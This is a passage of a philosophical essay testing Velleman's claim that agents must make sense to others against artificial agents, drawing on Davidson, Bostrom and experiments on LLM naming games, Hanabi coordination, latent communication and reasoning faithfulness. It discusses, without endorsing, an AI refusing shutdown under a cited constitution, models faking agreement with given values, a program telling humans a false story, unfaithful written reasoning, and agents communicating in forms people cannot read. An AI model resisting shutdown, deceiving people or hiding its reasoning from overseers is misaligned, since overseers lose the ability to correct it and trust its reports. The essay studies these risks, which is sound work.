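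Velleman could argue instead that no program could pursue complicated goals for long without understanding itself. The port program can't promise a berth for Thursday unless it can predict where it will have put the other ships by then, and it will plan better if it then does what it predicted. So a capable planner probably needs to know what it is going to do. But it could learn this by running its own planning routine in advance, without any account of its motives or character. The difference between knowing what one is doing and understanding why already weakened the argument from Anscombe, and it is much greater for a machine that can simulate itself.

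Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, describes some critics' charge that constitutivists switch between two meanings of "agency". The critics say that constitutivists mean agency of any sort when they argue that nobody can escape it, but a particular, optional sort when they derive norms from it. Elijah Millgram supports the charge with an analogy from computing. He thinks that theories of action describe different ways of controlling a process, much as programming styles do, and that it would be crazy for computer scientists to argue about which style is metaphysically necessary. Walden adds that someone who thought programs were by nature written in COBOL would have misunderstood what a program is.

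Walden compares agency with art, whose boundaries artists and their audiences keep disputing. He doesn't conclude that agency has no nature, but he thinks agents can't opt out of the dispute about it, just as artists can't opt out of the dispute about art. For artificial agents, though, Millgram's analogy is almost literally true, because how to organise their behaviour is an engineering problem, and acting in the light of a self-conception is one possible solution.

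### One aim for all actions, or one for each

Phil Clark objects that each action needs only its own aim of making sense, and his objection would hold even if every artificial agent acted in Velleman's sense. There may be no aim that all agents share, just as there may be nothing that all searchers aim to find. Clark's cook may sigh over his shrimp Alfredo without trying to make sense of the sigh, and a person who has never heard of the dish can still be an agent.

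Clark distinguishes two claims:

- Local inescapability: whatever someone does, she must aim to make sense in doing it if it is to count as an action.
- Global inescapability: there is some one motive that nobody who acts can lack.

Velleman needs the global claim because he wants to leave room for reasons that hold for all agents, but Clark thinks Velleman's theory of action supports only the local one. Clark argues that the wish not to fail in a search, which all searchers may share, can't be the motive that sets them looking, because it arises from their searches. People have this wish because they expect to need to find things. Velleman's shared motive, by contrast, has to be one from which a person could reason to a particular action.

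Velleman replies that searching is a poor comparison. Someone wondering whether to look for her keys may not yet aim to find them. But as soon as she wonders whether to do something, he says, she aims to do it only if it makes sense, and she can satisfy this aim by *not* doing it. She therefore already has the aim while choosing between options. He also thinks that a separate aim for each action would be hard to explain, whereas the general aim is just people's wish to understand the world, applied to themselves.

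The port program challenges both parts of this reply. It too has to compare options before settling on any, and it compares them by a single standard, the cost per container. So Velleman may well be right that choice requires an aim that covers all the options, but that aim needn't be intelligibility. He would answer that cost is the program's first-order aim, and that the program also needs a second-order aim before it can be said to choose. An opponent who counts picking the cheapest plan as choosing will see little need for the second aim.

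As for the wish to understand the world, a program that models the port must also model itself, since its own cranes are in the port. If its designers train it to make fewer wrong predictions, it could become more predictable to itself, and it would then have something like the drive that Velleman describes. But it could also improve its predictions without changing its behaviour. Which of these happens depends on how people build and train it, and does not follow from the fact that it chooses between plans.

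Velleman distinguishes between what agents can't escape because they are agents and what humans can't escape because of their nature. Humans can stop trying to understand themselves only for a while, by daydreaming, falling asleep or losing themselves in what they are doing. Clark ends by suggesting that Velleman might rest his case on this fact about humans and give up the claim about agents as such. The demands of practical reason would then belong to "the human point of view". That might be enough for a theory of human morality, though Clark says Velleman would still have to find reasons that rest only on the motive to understand oneself. The theory would not cover a machine that lacks this motive.

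### A naval clerk and a snorting dog

Velleman wrote about artificial agents some years before language models could hold a conversation. In "Virtual Selves", a chapter of *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, he starts with Second Life, an online world in which people act through animated figures called avatars. Players tend to act in keeping with their avatars, so a banker whose avatar is a ponytailed guitarist behaves like a jazz musician. To explain this, Velleman turns to software-controlled figures, which he calls synthetic agents.

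Velleman found two separate bodies of research on artificial agents. One concerned programs that can carry out open-ended tasks without help. These programs set priorities among goals, test strategies and revise plans. He grants that they can seem quite smart, but they come across as machines with "nobody home". The other body of research concerned what its researchers called believable agents, which give people the impression of dealing with a person.

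Computer scientists at the University of Memphis designed a program for the United States Navy to do the job of a detailer, the official sailors wrote to near the end of an assignment to negotiate their next posting. The program had to understand ordinary English and balance a sailor's skills and family needs against the available openings. It also had to coax and bully as a human detailer would, so that the sailor would forget he was writing to a computer. The designers gave it a model of the emotions, and it responded impatiently to sailors who left things to the last moment.

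Researchers in the Oz Project at Carnegie Mellon University looked to actors and film animators to learn what makes a character believable. A. Bryan Loyall, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on the subject, drew several requirements from what such artists had said about their work. A character needs a personality, has to express emotions, and has to seem to act of its own accord. Its face, posture, voice and words must also fit together at every moment, because a single lapse can spoil the effect.

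Two Disney animators recalled that before 1930 none of the studio's characters seemed to think. Mickey Mouse would see that he was in trouble, look around, find a solution and use it. Then a colleague animated a dog that looked into the camera and snorted, and the dog came to life. Velleman points out that Mickey was the one solving problems; in his view, the dog seemed alive because it seemed to know that an audience was watching and to mean its snort for them. He draws the same contrast between a person and a program that sends junk messages. The program's messages are intelligible too, but a person also shows how she understood the other person's last remark and adjusts her next one to how he seems to have understood hers.

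This is a perceptive account of what makes a character believable, and it fits Velleman's idea that people have to pass a social Turing Test. But it also counts against the claim that an artificial agent must be believable. By his own description, programs could already plan and pursue goals with no apparent person behind them. The detailer needed a personality because the Navy wanted sailors to accept their postings. If the Navy could have assigned sailors without persuading them, the detailer would not have needed one.

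The dog, moreover, had no idea that anybody was watching, though an animator drew it to look as if it did. Designers can likewise give a program an appearance of mutual understanding that has little to do with how it works. If a sailor gets a curt message and concludes that he'd better not ask for San Diego again, he has understood the detailer correctly only if its apparent impatience affects what it offers him. If it affects only the wording, he has learned only how the program words its messages, and it would have offered him San Diego on the third request.

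### Itself, its copies and its users

Even if an artificial agent had to make sense, it might not have to make sense to people. It could be what Velleman calls a minimal community of one, and it would not need everyday psychology to understand itself. Velleman came to accept that the Sherpa are agents even though they explain conduct by roles rather than motives. An artificial agent might explain its conduct to itself with a table of ten thousand weighted estimates, which it would understand very well but a human reader would not understand at all.

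An artificial agent might find other artificial agents easier to understand than humans. If a firm runs a thousand copies of one program, each copy can interpret the others by assuming they would do what it would do. This is charity in its purest form, and the assumption is true without any need to converge, because the copies were alike from the start. Programs by different makers would have more to work out. They might need common standards for making offers or signalling a problem, and those standards would be mores of a sort, though people might be unable to understand them.

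An artificial agent would need to make sense to humans only if it had to deal with them or had been given a drive to live among them. A designer could try to build in such a drive, but it would have to be a drive to connect with humans in particular. Otherwise the agent could satisfy it by connecting with its own copies, much as the spy might satisfy his with a single handler.

### Davidson on creatures nobody could interpret

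Donald Davidson's work suggests that humans can't drop out so easily. Charity, for him, was a condition on finding any thoughts in a creature at all. Applied to machines, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can attribute beliefs to a creature one by one. A program can't believe that a ship is late without other beliefs about ships, clocks and timetables.
2. An interpreter therefore has to work out its beliefs, desires and meanings together, and can do so only by assuming that it is mostly right, by her own lights, about the world around them both.
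3. If she can find no set of beliefs that is largely consistent and true, she has no ground for saying that it has beliefs.
4. Without beliefs it has no plans or intentions either, and so it performs no actions.
5. So anything that humans have grounds for calling an agent is something that humans can interpret.

This argument doesn't depend on any need for company, and it applies to machines and Martians as well as people. A defender of Velleman could use it to answer the worry about the table of estimates. If nobody could ever match the numbers to cranes, tides and ships, nobody would have grounds for saying that the table is how the program *understands* anything.

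One weak point is the inference from what we have grounds for saying to what is true. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand general relativity. If they were the only people in the world, they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. There might be beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds that of Nagel's imagined people. A very advanced machine could be such a being, and we would then be unable to understand some of its beliefs even if we could understand others, such as those about the weather.

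Davidson could reply that Nagel's nine-year-olds would understand most of what a physicist did, which would give them grounds for thinking that she had beliefs about something when she wrote equations. That seems right, but it means the argument allows for an agent that people can interpret when it orders lunch but not when it does whatever matters most to it. The conclusion also concerns only what to call an agent, and a machine that nobody could interpret at all might still close the port.

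Even if Davidson is right that humans can interpret every agent, it doesn't follow that every agent must share customs with humans. A naturalist may watch a jay hide some acorns while another jay looks on, then see the first jay come back later and move them. She can reasonably say that it moved them because the other bird had seen where they were. The jay has done nothing to help her understand this, and she and the jay don't share a way of life. She can interpret it because they share a physical world, including the acorns, and she has plenty of time to watch.

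Velleman's argument depended on how much time the interpreter has. The colleague in the lift had about a second to interpret the remark about Martin, whereas Davidson's interpreter can take as long as she likes. Engineers might likewise spend a month studying the port program's records and find that it held back a crane on Tuesday because it expected fog. This would show that the program had been interpretable all along, even though its behaviour made no sense to the crane driver at the time. Davidson's argument does not require the program to be generous, which would have meant behaving so that the driver could follow it as it happened.

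### A harmful goal that everyone can follow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill in finding means to ends. A machine could be far better at this than any human and still have making paperclips as its only final goal.

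If Velleman's theory conflicted with this thesis, agents would be unable to have at least some dreadful goals, which would be very good news. Suppose an artificial agent wants there to be as many working sundials as possible. It buys a quarry and pays its masons well and on time. It publishes its plans and answers questions about them. When trees shade the sundials, it buys the orchard and cuts them down. Later it buys and demolishes blocks of flats on the sunny side of town. Anyone, including the tenants left with nowhere to live, can explain every step by what the agent wants and what it believes about shadows.

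One might object that people can't understand why anybody would want what the sundial agent wants. Anscombe thought that if a man says he wants a saucer of mud, and can't say what would be good about having one, we can't make sense of him. Part of interpreting others charitably, too, is assuming that they want what we consider good, and the sundial agent doesn't fit that assumption. If intelligibility required final goals that humans could see the point of, it would rule out many of the goals that worry people.

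Velleman's kind of intelligibility doesn't seem to require familiar motives. One only has to see what in the agent caused the action, and a strange motive can cause an action as well as a familiar one. The town could even find out where the motive came from. Perhaps a company trained the agent on a garden-design game in which sundials scored points. People are also quite good at following others whose aims they don't share, as they do when reading crime novels. Charity about beliefs is the main thing that makes this possible here, because someone who knows that the agent is right about shadows, prices and masonry only needs to be told about the sundials to understand what it does.

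Goals that people understand can also be dangerous. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) contains a constitution, a set of written principles for an AI system, that draws on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Its principles include preferring clear explanation to vague assertion, giving reasons for refusing a request and avoiding manipulative language, all of which would make the system easier to understand. But the system must also put its own rational virtue first, and helping humans is commendable only insofar as it helps the system exercise that virtue. One article concerns requests aimed at silencing or destroying the system. A system that followed these principles might refuse to let anyone switch it off and explain its reasons clearly.

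Bostrom allowed some exceptions to his thesis. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motives, and a mind that could rewrite itself and badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, notes that Bostrom calls his three constraints weak, and argues that at least two of them seem strong. Even if Cannon is right, the constraints concern which goals a mind can hold and keep, and a goal can satisfy them whether or not anybody else understands it. Velleman's theory might also require that an agent be able to make sense of itself as pursuing the goal. That would exclude goals too muddled for anyone to act on, but it would not exclude the sundial goal.

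The thesis is only about which combinations are possible. A commenter on *Three types of constraints in the space of agents*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts the thesis but points out that agents either evolve or are made by other agents. The makers presumably want something useful, so we are less likely to meet an agent with an arbitrary goal than a flawed attempt at a helpful tool. This is a sensible point about likelihood, and the sundial agent is arguably such an attempt. But if so, its makers' purposes, rather than a need to make sense to humans, limit what it wants.

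### Needing people's cooperation

An agent with no drive toward company might still have practical reasons to be understood. The sundial agent, for example, needs masons, who want to know what they are building. Walden similarly argues that people invent new ways to live by modifying existing ones, and that their inventions succeed only if others recognise them. A French professor needs students, colleagues and university administrators who treat her as one. An artificial agent trying to work as a bookkeeper would need clients who recognised its work as bookkeeping.

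Such reasons last only as long as the dependence does. The earlier greeting example, in which a kiss was better than a handshake only when *p* > (1 + *e*)/2, shows how they might run out. Suppose a trading program can make its offers in plain language with its reasons attached, which people can follow, or in a compressed code that only other programs can read. Matching the partner is worth 1 and a mismatch is worth 0. The code is quicker, which adds *e* whoever the partner is. Let *p* now be the share of partners who are human. With *e* = 0.4, plain language is better for the program only when more than 70 per cent of its partners are human. If that share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the program does better to switch to code, although most of its partners still can't read it.

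That assumes the program has to use one style for everybody. If it can tell people from programs, it can use plain language with people, where it gets 1, and code with other programs, where it gets 1 + *e*. Suppose that keeping up both styles costs it an amount *c* on each deal. On average it then gets

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 + *e*) − *c*,

which is more than it would get from code alone as long as *p*(1 − *e*) > *c*. The table takes *e* as 0.4 and *c* as 0.06.

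| Human share of partners (*p*) | Plain language only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.32 |

So the program keeps talking to people until they make up less than a tenth of its partners, which is much more reassuring than 70 per cent. But it now gives one account of itself to people and another to machines, and nothing in the model makes the two agree. Velleman thought honesty was simpler than keeping up two stories, but a program that already has to speak in two styles may need little extra effort to tell a false story in one of them.

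The model counts every partner equally, but a few people may matter far more than the rest. If five per cent of the program's partners are human but they supply its electricity, it still has a strong reason to explain itself to them. The model can allow for this if *p* stands for the share of the program's needs that humans control. The program's reason to be understood then depends on how much power people keep, and it is weakest when they have little, which is when they would most want to understand the program.

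People can also cooperate without fully understanding each other. Millgram worries that modern specialists have become "logical aliens" to one another, because each field has its own standards of argument that outsiders can't follow. Yet a patient takes a tablet without understanding the pharmacologist's reasons for recommending it, and the pharmacologist trusts a statistician whose methods she couldn't check. Both rely on qualifications and past results. People might cooperate with an artificial agent on the same terms, as long as its results were good. It would have to be predictable in the ways they cared about, but this is much less demanding than being intelligible.

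### Agents that learn from human text

Some existing artificial agents are built on language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about why people do things. In "Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" (2023), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini discussed language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model to pursue a goal and that store their goals, memories and plans as sentences in ordinary language. One such program might have the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party, record that a neighbour has agreed to come, and decide to buy decorations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that folk psychology predicts what these agents do, since they function as though they had beliefs and desires, and that people can find out what an agent is planning by reading its plan.

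If they are right, language agents start out knowing what a joke, a promise or an apology is, along with most of the other doables of the communities whose writing they learned from. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes a related argument about values, suggesting that humans and "digital agents" can probably have a lot in common simply as agents, whatever they are made of. Its criteria for being such an agent include responding to reasons and having a stable personality. It also holds that such systems need others to accept them as agents, much as Velleman holds that people do. But it argues that current language models have an incentive to fake agreement with the values people give them while secretly pursuing their own goals. A model that does this needs to understand human psychology as well as an honest one does.

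Later findings and arguments complicate the idea that people can know an agent's mind from what it writes. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models often picked (A) when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. So a written reason may make sense as folk psychology without being what produced the answer. Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2025) thought that developers could still learn a lot by monitoring what models write while they reason, but warned that this might not last, because models trained mainly to get good results might drift away from language that people can read.

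In "Role play with large language models", Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) imagined a game of twenty questions with a language model that is supposed to have thought of an object. Each of its answers fits the earlier ones, but if the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object, because it never settled on one. They proposed that we think of such a system as playing a part. This raises a doubt that bears directly on Velleman. His agent also plays a part, but he plays himself, and what he shows is meant to be true of him. The model's replies are as consistent as an improviser's, but there is perhaps nobody in particular they are true of. An agent with a written memory is better off in this respect, since it could write down at the start that it was thinking of a teapot and check the note later.

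Inchul Yum's objection in "Language Agents and Malevolent Design" (2024) would apply even if language agents were completely transparent. If people can give an agent goals in plain language and count on it to pursue them, so can criminals and terrorists. Their agents would be as easy to understand as anyone else's, at least for people with access to the agents' plans.

The traits language models share with humans come from how people made them. This is closer to Zawidzki's account, in which others shape a child's mind before the child thinks about being understood, than to Velleman's, in which people make themselves understandable because they need to be. Children usually come to want to be understood too, and most keep their habits once nobody corrects them. By contrast, a bookkeeping agent that a company retrains to close accounts faster may stop writing notes in the margin.

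## Conventions among artificial agents in experiments

The bookkeeping agent is hypothetical, but researchers have often made real artificial agents coordinate with each other or with people. Their experiments bear on three claims mostly assumed in the examples so far: that agents who have to coordinate develop shared conventions, that these conventions are arbitrary, and that outsiders can follow them. The experiments support the first claim most strongly.

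### Agreeing on a letter

In the naming game, two players who can't confer each pick a name, and they score if they pick the same one. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play it in groups of 24. A program drew two agents at random and showed each ten letters in a random order. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the choices and scores from its last five meetings. The prompt didn't mention a group, so agents had no indication that they had more than one partner.

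At first, most pairs of agents gave different letters. Several letters were about equally popular before one became more common, until every agent gave it every time. This happened with all four models (three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet). All but the oldest model reached agreement within about 15 rounds, where a round is as many meetings as there are agents. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 names also reached agreement.

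The agents mostly repeated a choice that had matched their partner's and switched after one that hadn't. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after matching their first partner and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after failing to match. The result looks like a convention in Lewis's sense, except that Lewis also required common knowledge of what people in the group do, and these agents didn't know that there was a group.

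Some letters became the convention far more often than others, although any letter would have served equally well. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups settled on A, which individual agents overwhelmingly preferred from the start. When the choice was limited to ten letters that did not include A, Claude agents with no memory chose about evenly among them, but groups of Claude agents still favoured particular letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

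They traced how it arises in the game with Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in its first meeting and 48.7 per cent in its second, both close to even. By the third, it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, because the model responded differently to histories that were mirror images of each other. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time, rather than the 85 per cent that symmetry would require.

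Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that such biases grow with group size. They measured how four models respond to every possible memory and used these measurements to simulate groups much larger than they could have run directly. When copies of GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63 per cent at the smallest size shown to 100 per cent at the largest. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Groups did not always choose the word that individuals preferred. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

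These conventions are arbitrary in that the other word would have worked just as well, but a large group may have almost no chance of settling on it. As with O'Connor's unfair customs, this can happen even if nobody in the group favoured the outcome. However, every agent in a group ran on the same model, and mixed groups might not settle on the same word as consistently.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions by adding agents that always gave one letter to groups whose members remembered only the other. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on how strongly it favoured the established letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started with the letter they favoured less abandoned it even when no dissenters were added.

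### Whether the agents were only remembering

Language models have learned from a great deal of social science, and Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspected that the agents were reproducing it. They showed the rules of the game to fourteen models and asked whether the set-up was familiar. Most recognised a coordination game and answered that after a success one should repeat the same choice. Many also predicted that everyone would converge. An agent that works out a convention with its partners and one that acts out a textbook would behave in the same way, so agreement alone can't tell them apart. (People aren't immune either. Barrie and Törnberg mention a finding that economics students are more likely to reach the textbook result.)

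In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that all the models they questioned answered as if they were playing with one partner. Someone with one partner should stick to the first letter that works. If every agent in a group did this, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. Textbooks also contain no rule for which letter should win, and an agent following a script wouldn't switch to a minority's letter. These are good reasons to think the agents respond to one another, but they don't show how much of the agreement existed before the agents met.

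Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with twelve fairly small models that anyone can download. Ten of them formed conventions, some suspiciously fast. In five models, all of the first twenty meetings produced a match, always on the first name in the list. Every agent had seen the same names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, the agents in these five models still agreed on the same name as before, but they needed 75 to 129 meetings, up from no more than 50, the fewest that the test for agreement allowed. In a standard mathematical model of the game, whose agents start with no preferences, agreement takes about 2,000 meetings.

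Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the beginning, so their study doesn't have this flaw. But their groups that settled on A probably agreed in much the same way, through a preference that all the agents already had because they were identical copies.

Other results of Bin Tareaf's give reason not to rely on any one set-up. One model reached agreement in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described each agent's character, but in none when a table replaced the sentence. In all seven models for which it could be estimated, the share of dissenters needed to overturn a name was outside the human range, which Bin Tareaf gives as 21 to 25 per cent. The study used only models that could run on a single graphics card, and larger ones may well be steadier.

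In these games any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave each of sixteen agents just three neighbours and ran the game 432 times with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neighbours learned to match in 85 to nearly 100 per cent of meetings, depending on the network and how much they remembered. But several letters often remained in use, especially in networks made up of tight clusters. Agents that linked two clusters did worse than the rest because they kept meeting partners with different habits.

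This resembles Velleman's explanation of why what counts as ordinary differs between Omaha and Ramallah. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that they could predict the agents' choices better by assuming that each agent picks whatever it expects its partner to pick than by assuming that it repeats whatever has worked before. This is what one would expect from Lewis's account.

### Partners who have never met

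A convention that works inside a group can be useless outside it. In zero-shot coordination, an agent has to cooperate straight away with a partner it never trained with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the difficulty with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and both get a point if they pull the same one. They can only guess, so they succeed one time in ten.

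Now suppose that one of the ten levers is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. Two strangers who each choose at random among the nine better levers pick the same one one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. If both pull the worse lever, the only one that stands out, they get 0.9. Agents that practise together learn to pull one of the 1-point levers instead, and then fail with anyone who has settled on a different one.

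The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They have to play the cards of each colour in ascending order, the best score is 25, and a third mistake ends the game. Players can give a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, so conventions about what a hint implies are useful. Agents that had learned by playing with themselves averaged 23.97 in such games. When Hu and colleagues paired them with agents trained separately in the same way, the average fell to 2.52. The agents' conventions had worked in their own training but conflicted with each other. For example, one agent used a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, and the partner took it as an instruction to play the second.

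The remedy, other-play, gives the two players randomly different labels for the colours during training. A private agreement that blue means "discard" then fails, so agents have to rely on hints that work whatever the labels are. This raised the average score when separately trained agents played together from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to predict which cards are playable raised it to 17.65 on its own, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07.

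Hu and colleagues then asked twenty members of a board-game club to play one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. The self-play bot averaged 20.99 with machine partners whose training differed from its own only in the random starting point, so a system can be quite easy for similar machines to follow but hard for people. Hu and colleagues found the other-play bot's hints easy to understand, although it didn't play like an experienced human either.

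Both bots' averages with people are inflated because players kept their points when a third mistake ended the game. *The Convention Gap* (2026), a later study of Hanabi, also reports scores under the standard rule, which gives zero for such games. Under that rule, the self-play bot could have averaged at most 3.75 with people, since 85 per cent of its games ended this way. The other-play bot could have averaged at most 13.75, since 45 per cent of its games did.

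Testing agents with people is slow and expensive, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used a large collection of human games to train stand-ins that play Hanabi as people do, which other researchers can use to test their agents. The team released only 3,079 games for training, to encourage methods that learn human conventions from few examples. They still regarded smooth coordination with people as an open problem.

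Language models seem to have less trouble than earlier agents with unfamiliar partners, at least when the partners are other language models. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 at Hanabi with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok player and one or more o4-mini players scored in between, whereas earlier agents' scores would have collapsed. This is preliminary evidence from a single pair of models. A likely explanation is that both models learned many of the same conventions from human writing, which would let them follow each other's play.

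Two other studies used Overcooked, a video game in which players share a cramped kitchen. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played a round with each of six kinds of agent and then rated whether it had adapted to them, acted like a human or got in their way. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), players had four-minute games, which give an agent more time to adapt, and then answered questions about trust and teamwork.

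Researchers have good reason to ask such questions, because a high score doesn't show that the person understood the agent. An agent might learn a cook's habits so well that it always has an onion ready for her, while she has no idea what it will do next or why. The agent could then predict her, but the two wouldn't be mutually intelligible.

### Rules with no direct benefit

A newcomer also needs to know whether a group enforces its rules. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that apparently pointless rules can help newcomers learn this. They call a rule silly if it has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, and important if it does, such as a rule about sharing food or hurting people. In their simulations, when groups lost confidence that the important rules would be enforced, those with silly rules retained more of their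 members, provided that the silly rules were not too burdensome.

Silly rules help because they give people more to observe. Suppose a newcomer thinks it equally likely that her village is strict, so that people punish 80 per cent of offences, or lax, so that they punish 20 per cent. Each punishment she sees multiplies the odds that the village is strict by four, so after three in a row the odds are 64 to 1. If the only rule is against theft, and there is one theft a month, seeing three punishments takes her about three months. If the villagers also punish people for wearing brown hats, and somebody wears one every day, it takes three days.

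She has to assume that people who punish others over hats also punish theft. That may often be true, but a village could be strict about hats and do nothing about thieves, in which case she would wrongly expect thieves to be punished.

On Velleman's account of mores, the need to interpret one another gives people little reason to care whether a ceremonial hat is hemp or silk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' argument adds a possible reason, since insisting on hemp could be useful even though nothing else depends on it. But this would show the group's willingness to enforce its rules, not anyone's reasons for acting.

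*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The agents gathered berries, including a poisonous kind that harmed them only after a delay, and they could punish each other for eating forbidden kinds. At least in the middle stages of training, the agents learned to enforce and obey the rules faster and more reliably when a harmless berry was forbidden as well as the poisonous one, presumably because the extra rule gave them more practice.

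*Reading the Room* (2026) makes language models newcomers to a community that enforces rules without stating them. The models take part in debates and have to work out the rules from how other members react. The researchers made up the 48 norms, such as one requiring more than 400 words. The models can't have read about these norms beforehand, so the design avoids much of the problem that Barrie and Törnberg raised. A model that learned the norms would show that an outsider can pick up local conventions from enforcement. Because these norms have no purpose, learning them wouldn't show that a model can understand what a norm is for.

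### Exchanging internal states instead of text

Language models can also exchange information in a form that people can't read, unlike the letters, hints and debates in these experiments. As a model processes a text, it builds up large arrays of numbers, which it uses to produce each new word. Normally one agent puts its results into words and another reads them, which takes time and can lose detail. In latent communication, the first agent passes some of these numbers directly to the second.

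This can be much faster. In early experiments with pairs of models that had different information, the method in Rossi, Raghunath and Wu's *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) was 8.5 times as fast as text. It also increased the number of exactly correct answers by 23 per cent and raised F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, by 7.5 per cent. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) compares another method with text and with an earlier latent method, using different tasks and pairs of Qwen3 models. When the receiving model hadn't seen the sender's context, the new method beat both in 33 of 36 combinations. In the example of the trading program, *e* stood for gains like these.

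Other results are less favourable. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which latent messages matched text but never outperformed it. It also cites an audit by Zhang and Emu, who found that agents can seem to communicate while the messages contribute very little. *Draft-KV* (2026) tests for this by checking whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which message arrives. If the wrong message helps as much as the right one, the receiver isn't using the message's content.

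Developers also have practical reasons to keep agents communicating in text. The method in *Agent Primitives* (2026) assumes that both agents have the same internal parameters, and models that differ usually need a way to translate between their internal states. Any language model can read text, and according to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), the multi-agent systems now in use coordinate only in natural language. A company that wants its agents to work with other companies' agents, or expects to replace one model with another, therefore has a reason to use text even if no person ever reads it. That reason will weaken if translation comes to require few computing resources, and the translator that Rossi and colleagues built takes up only 13 megabytes.

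Developers also want to read what a model writes while it reasons. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that it had trained mainly to get right answers. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. When training its main model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the model perform slightly worse, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred reasoning they could read.

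Readable reasoning can still omit what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to questions. When a model had evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes used words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" in its reasoning in ways that were hard to interpret. A reader might learn this usage, as the child in Winch's example learned to say "it's raining" on dry days, but only if the model used the words consistently. These results from 2025 models don't settle how readable newer models' reasoning is, since that depends on how developers train them.

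*Draft-KV* offers a partial compromise. The researchers first train the system so that text can be reconstructed from its latent messages, and then use those messages for a task. People could then recover some of what one agent passes to another, though the reconstruction may omit some of what affects the receiver.

### Coordination without a constitutive aim

Researchers running the coordination games gave their agents a goal that required matching. Flint Ashery and colleagues offered 100 points for a match, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert told each agent that its sole objective was to maximise its score. Hanabi players share a single score. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), agents develop their own symbols to refer to things in a game, and the training optimises mutual understanding. These experiments show that agents with such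 a goal can often reach agreement without central direction, but they can't show that agents have the goal simply because they act.

If a prompt offered 100 points for *differing* from one's partner, an agent that followed it would try to be hard to predict. Its behavior would seem to count as action just as much as when it was rewarded for matching. Velleman could reply that the agent would still make sense to itself as a player trying to win. If so, the aim he cares about is separate from the aim of matching, which is all the naming game measures.

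Matching a letter also takes very little understanding, because an agent can expect Q without knowing why its partner gives Q. By contrast, the flatmate who brought tea after a quarrel needed the other flatmate to see it as a peace offering, and it wouldn't have helped much if the other had only predicted the tea.

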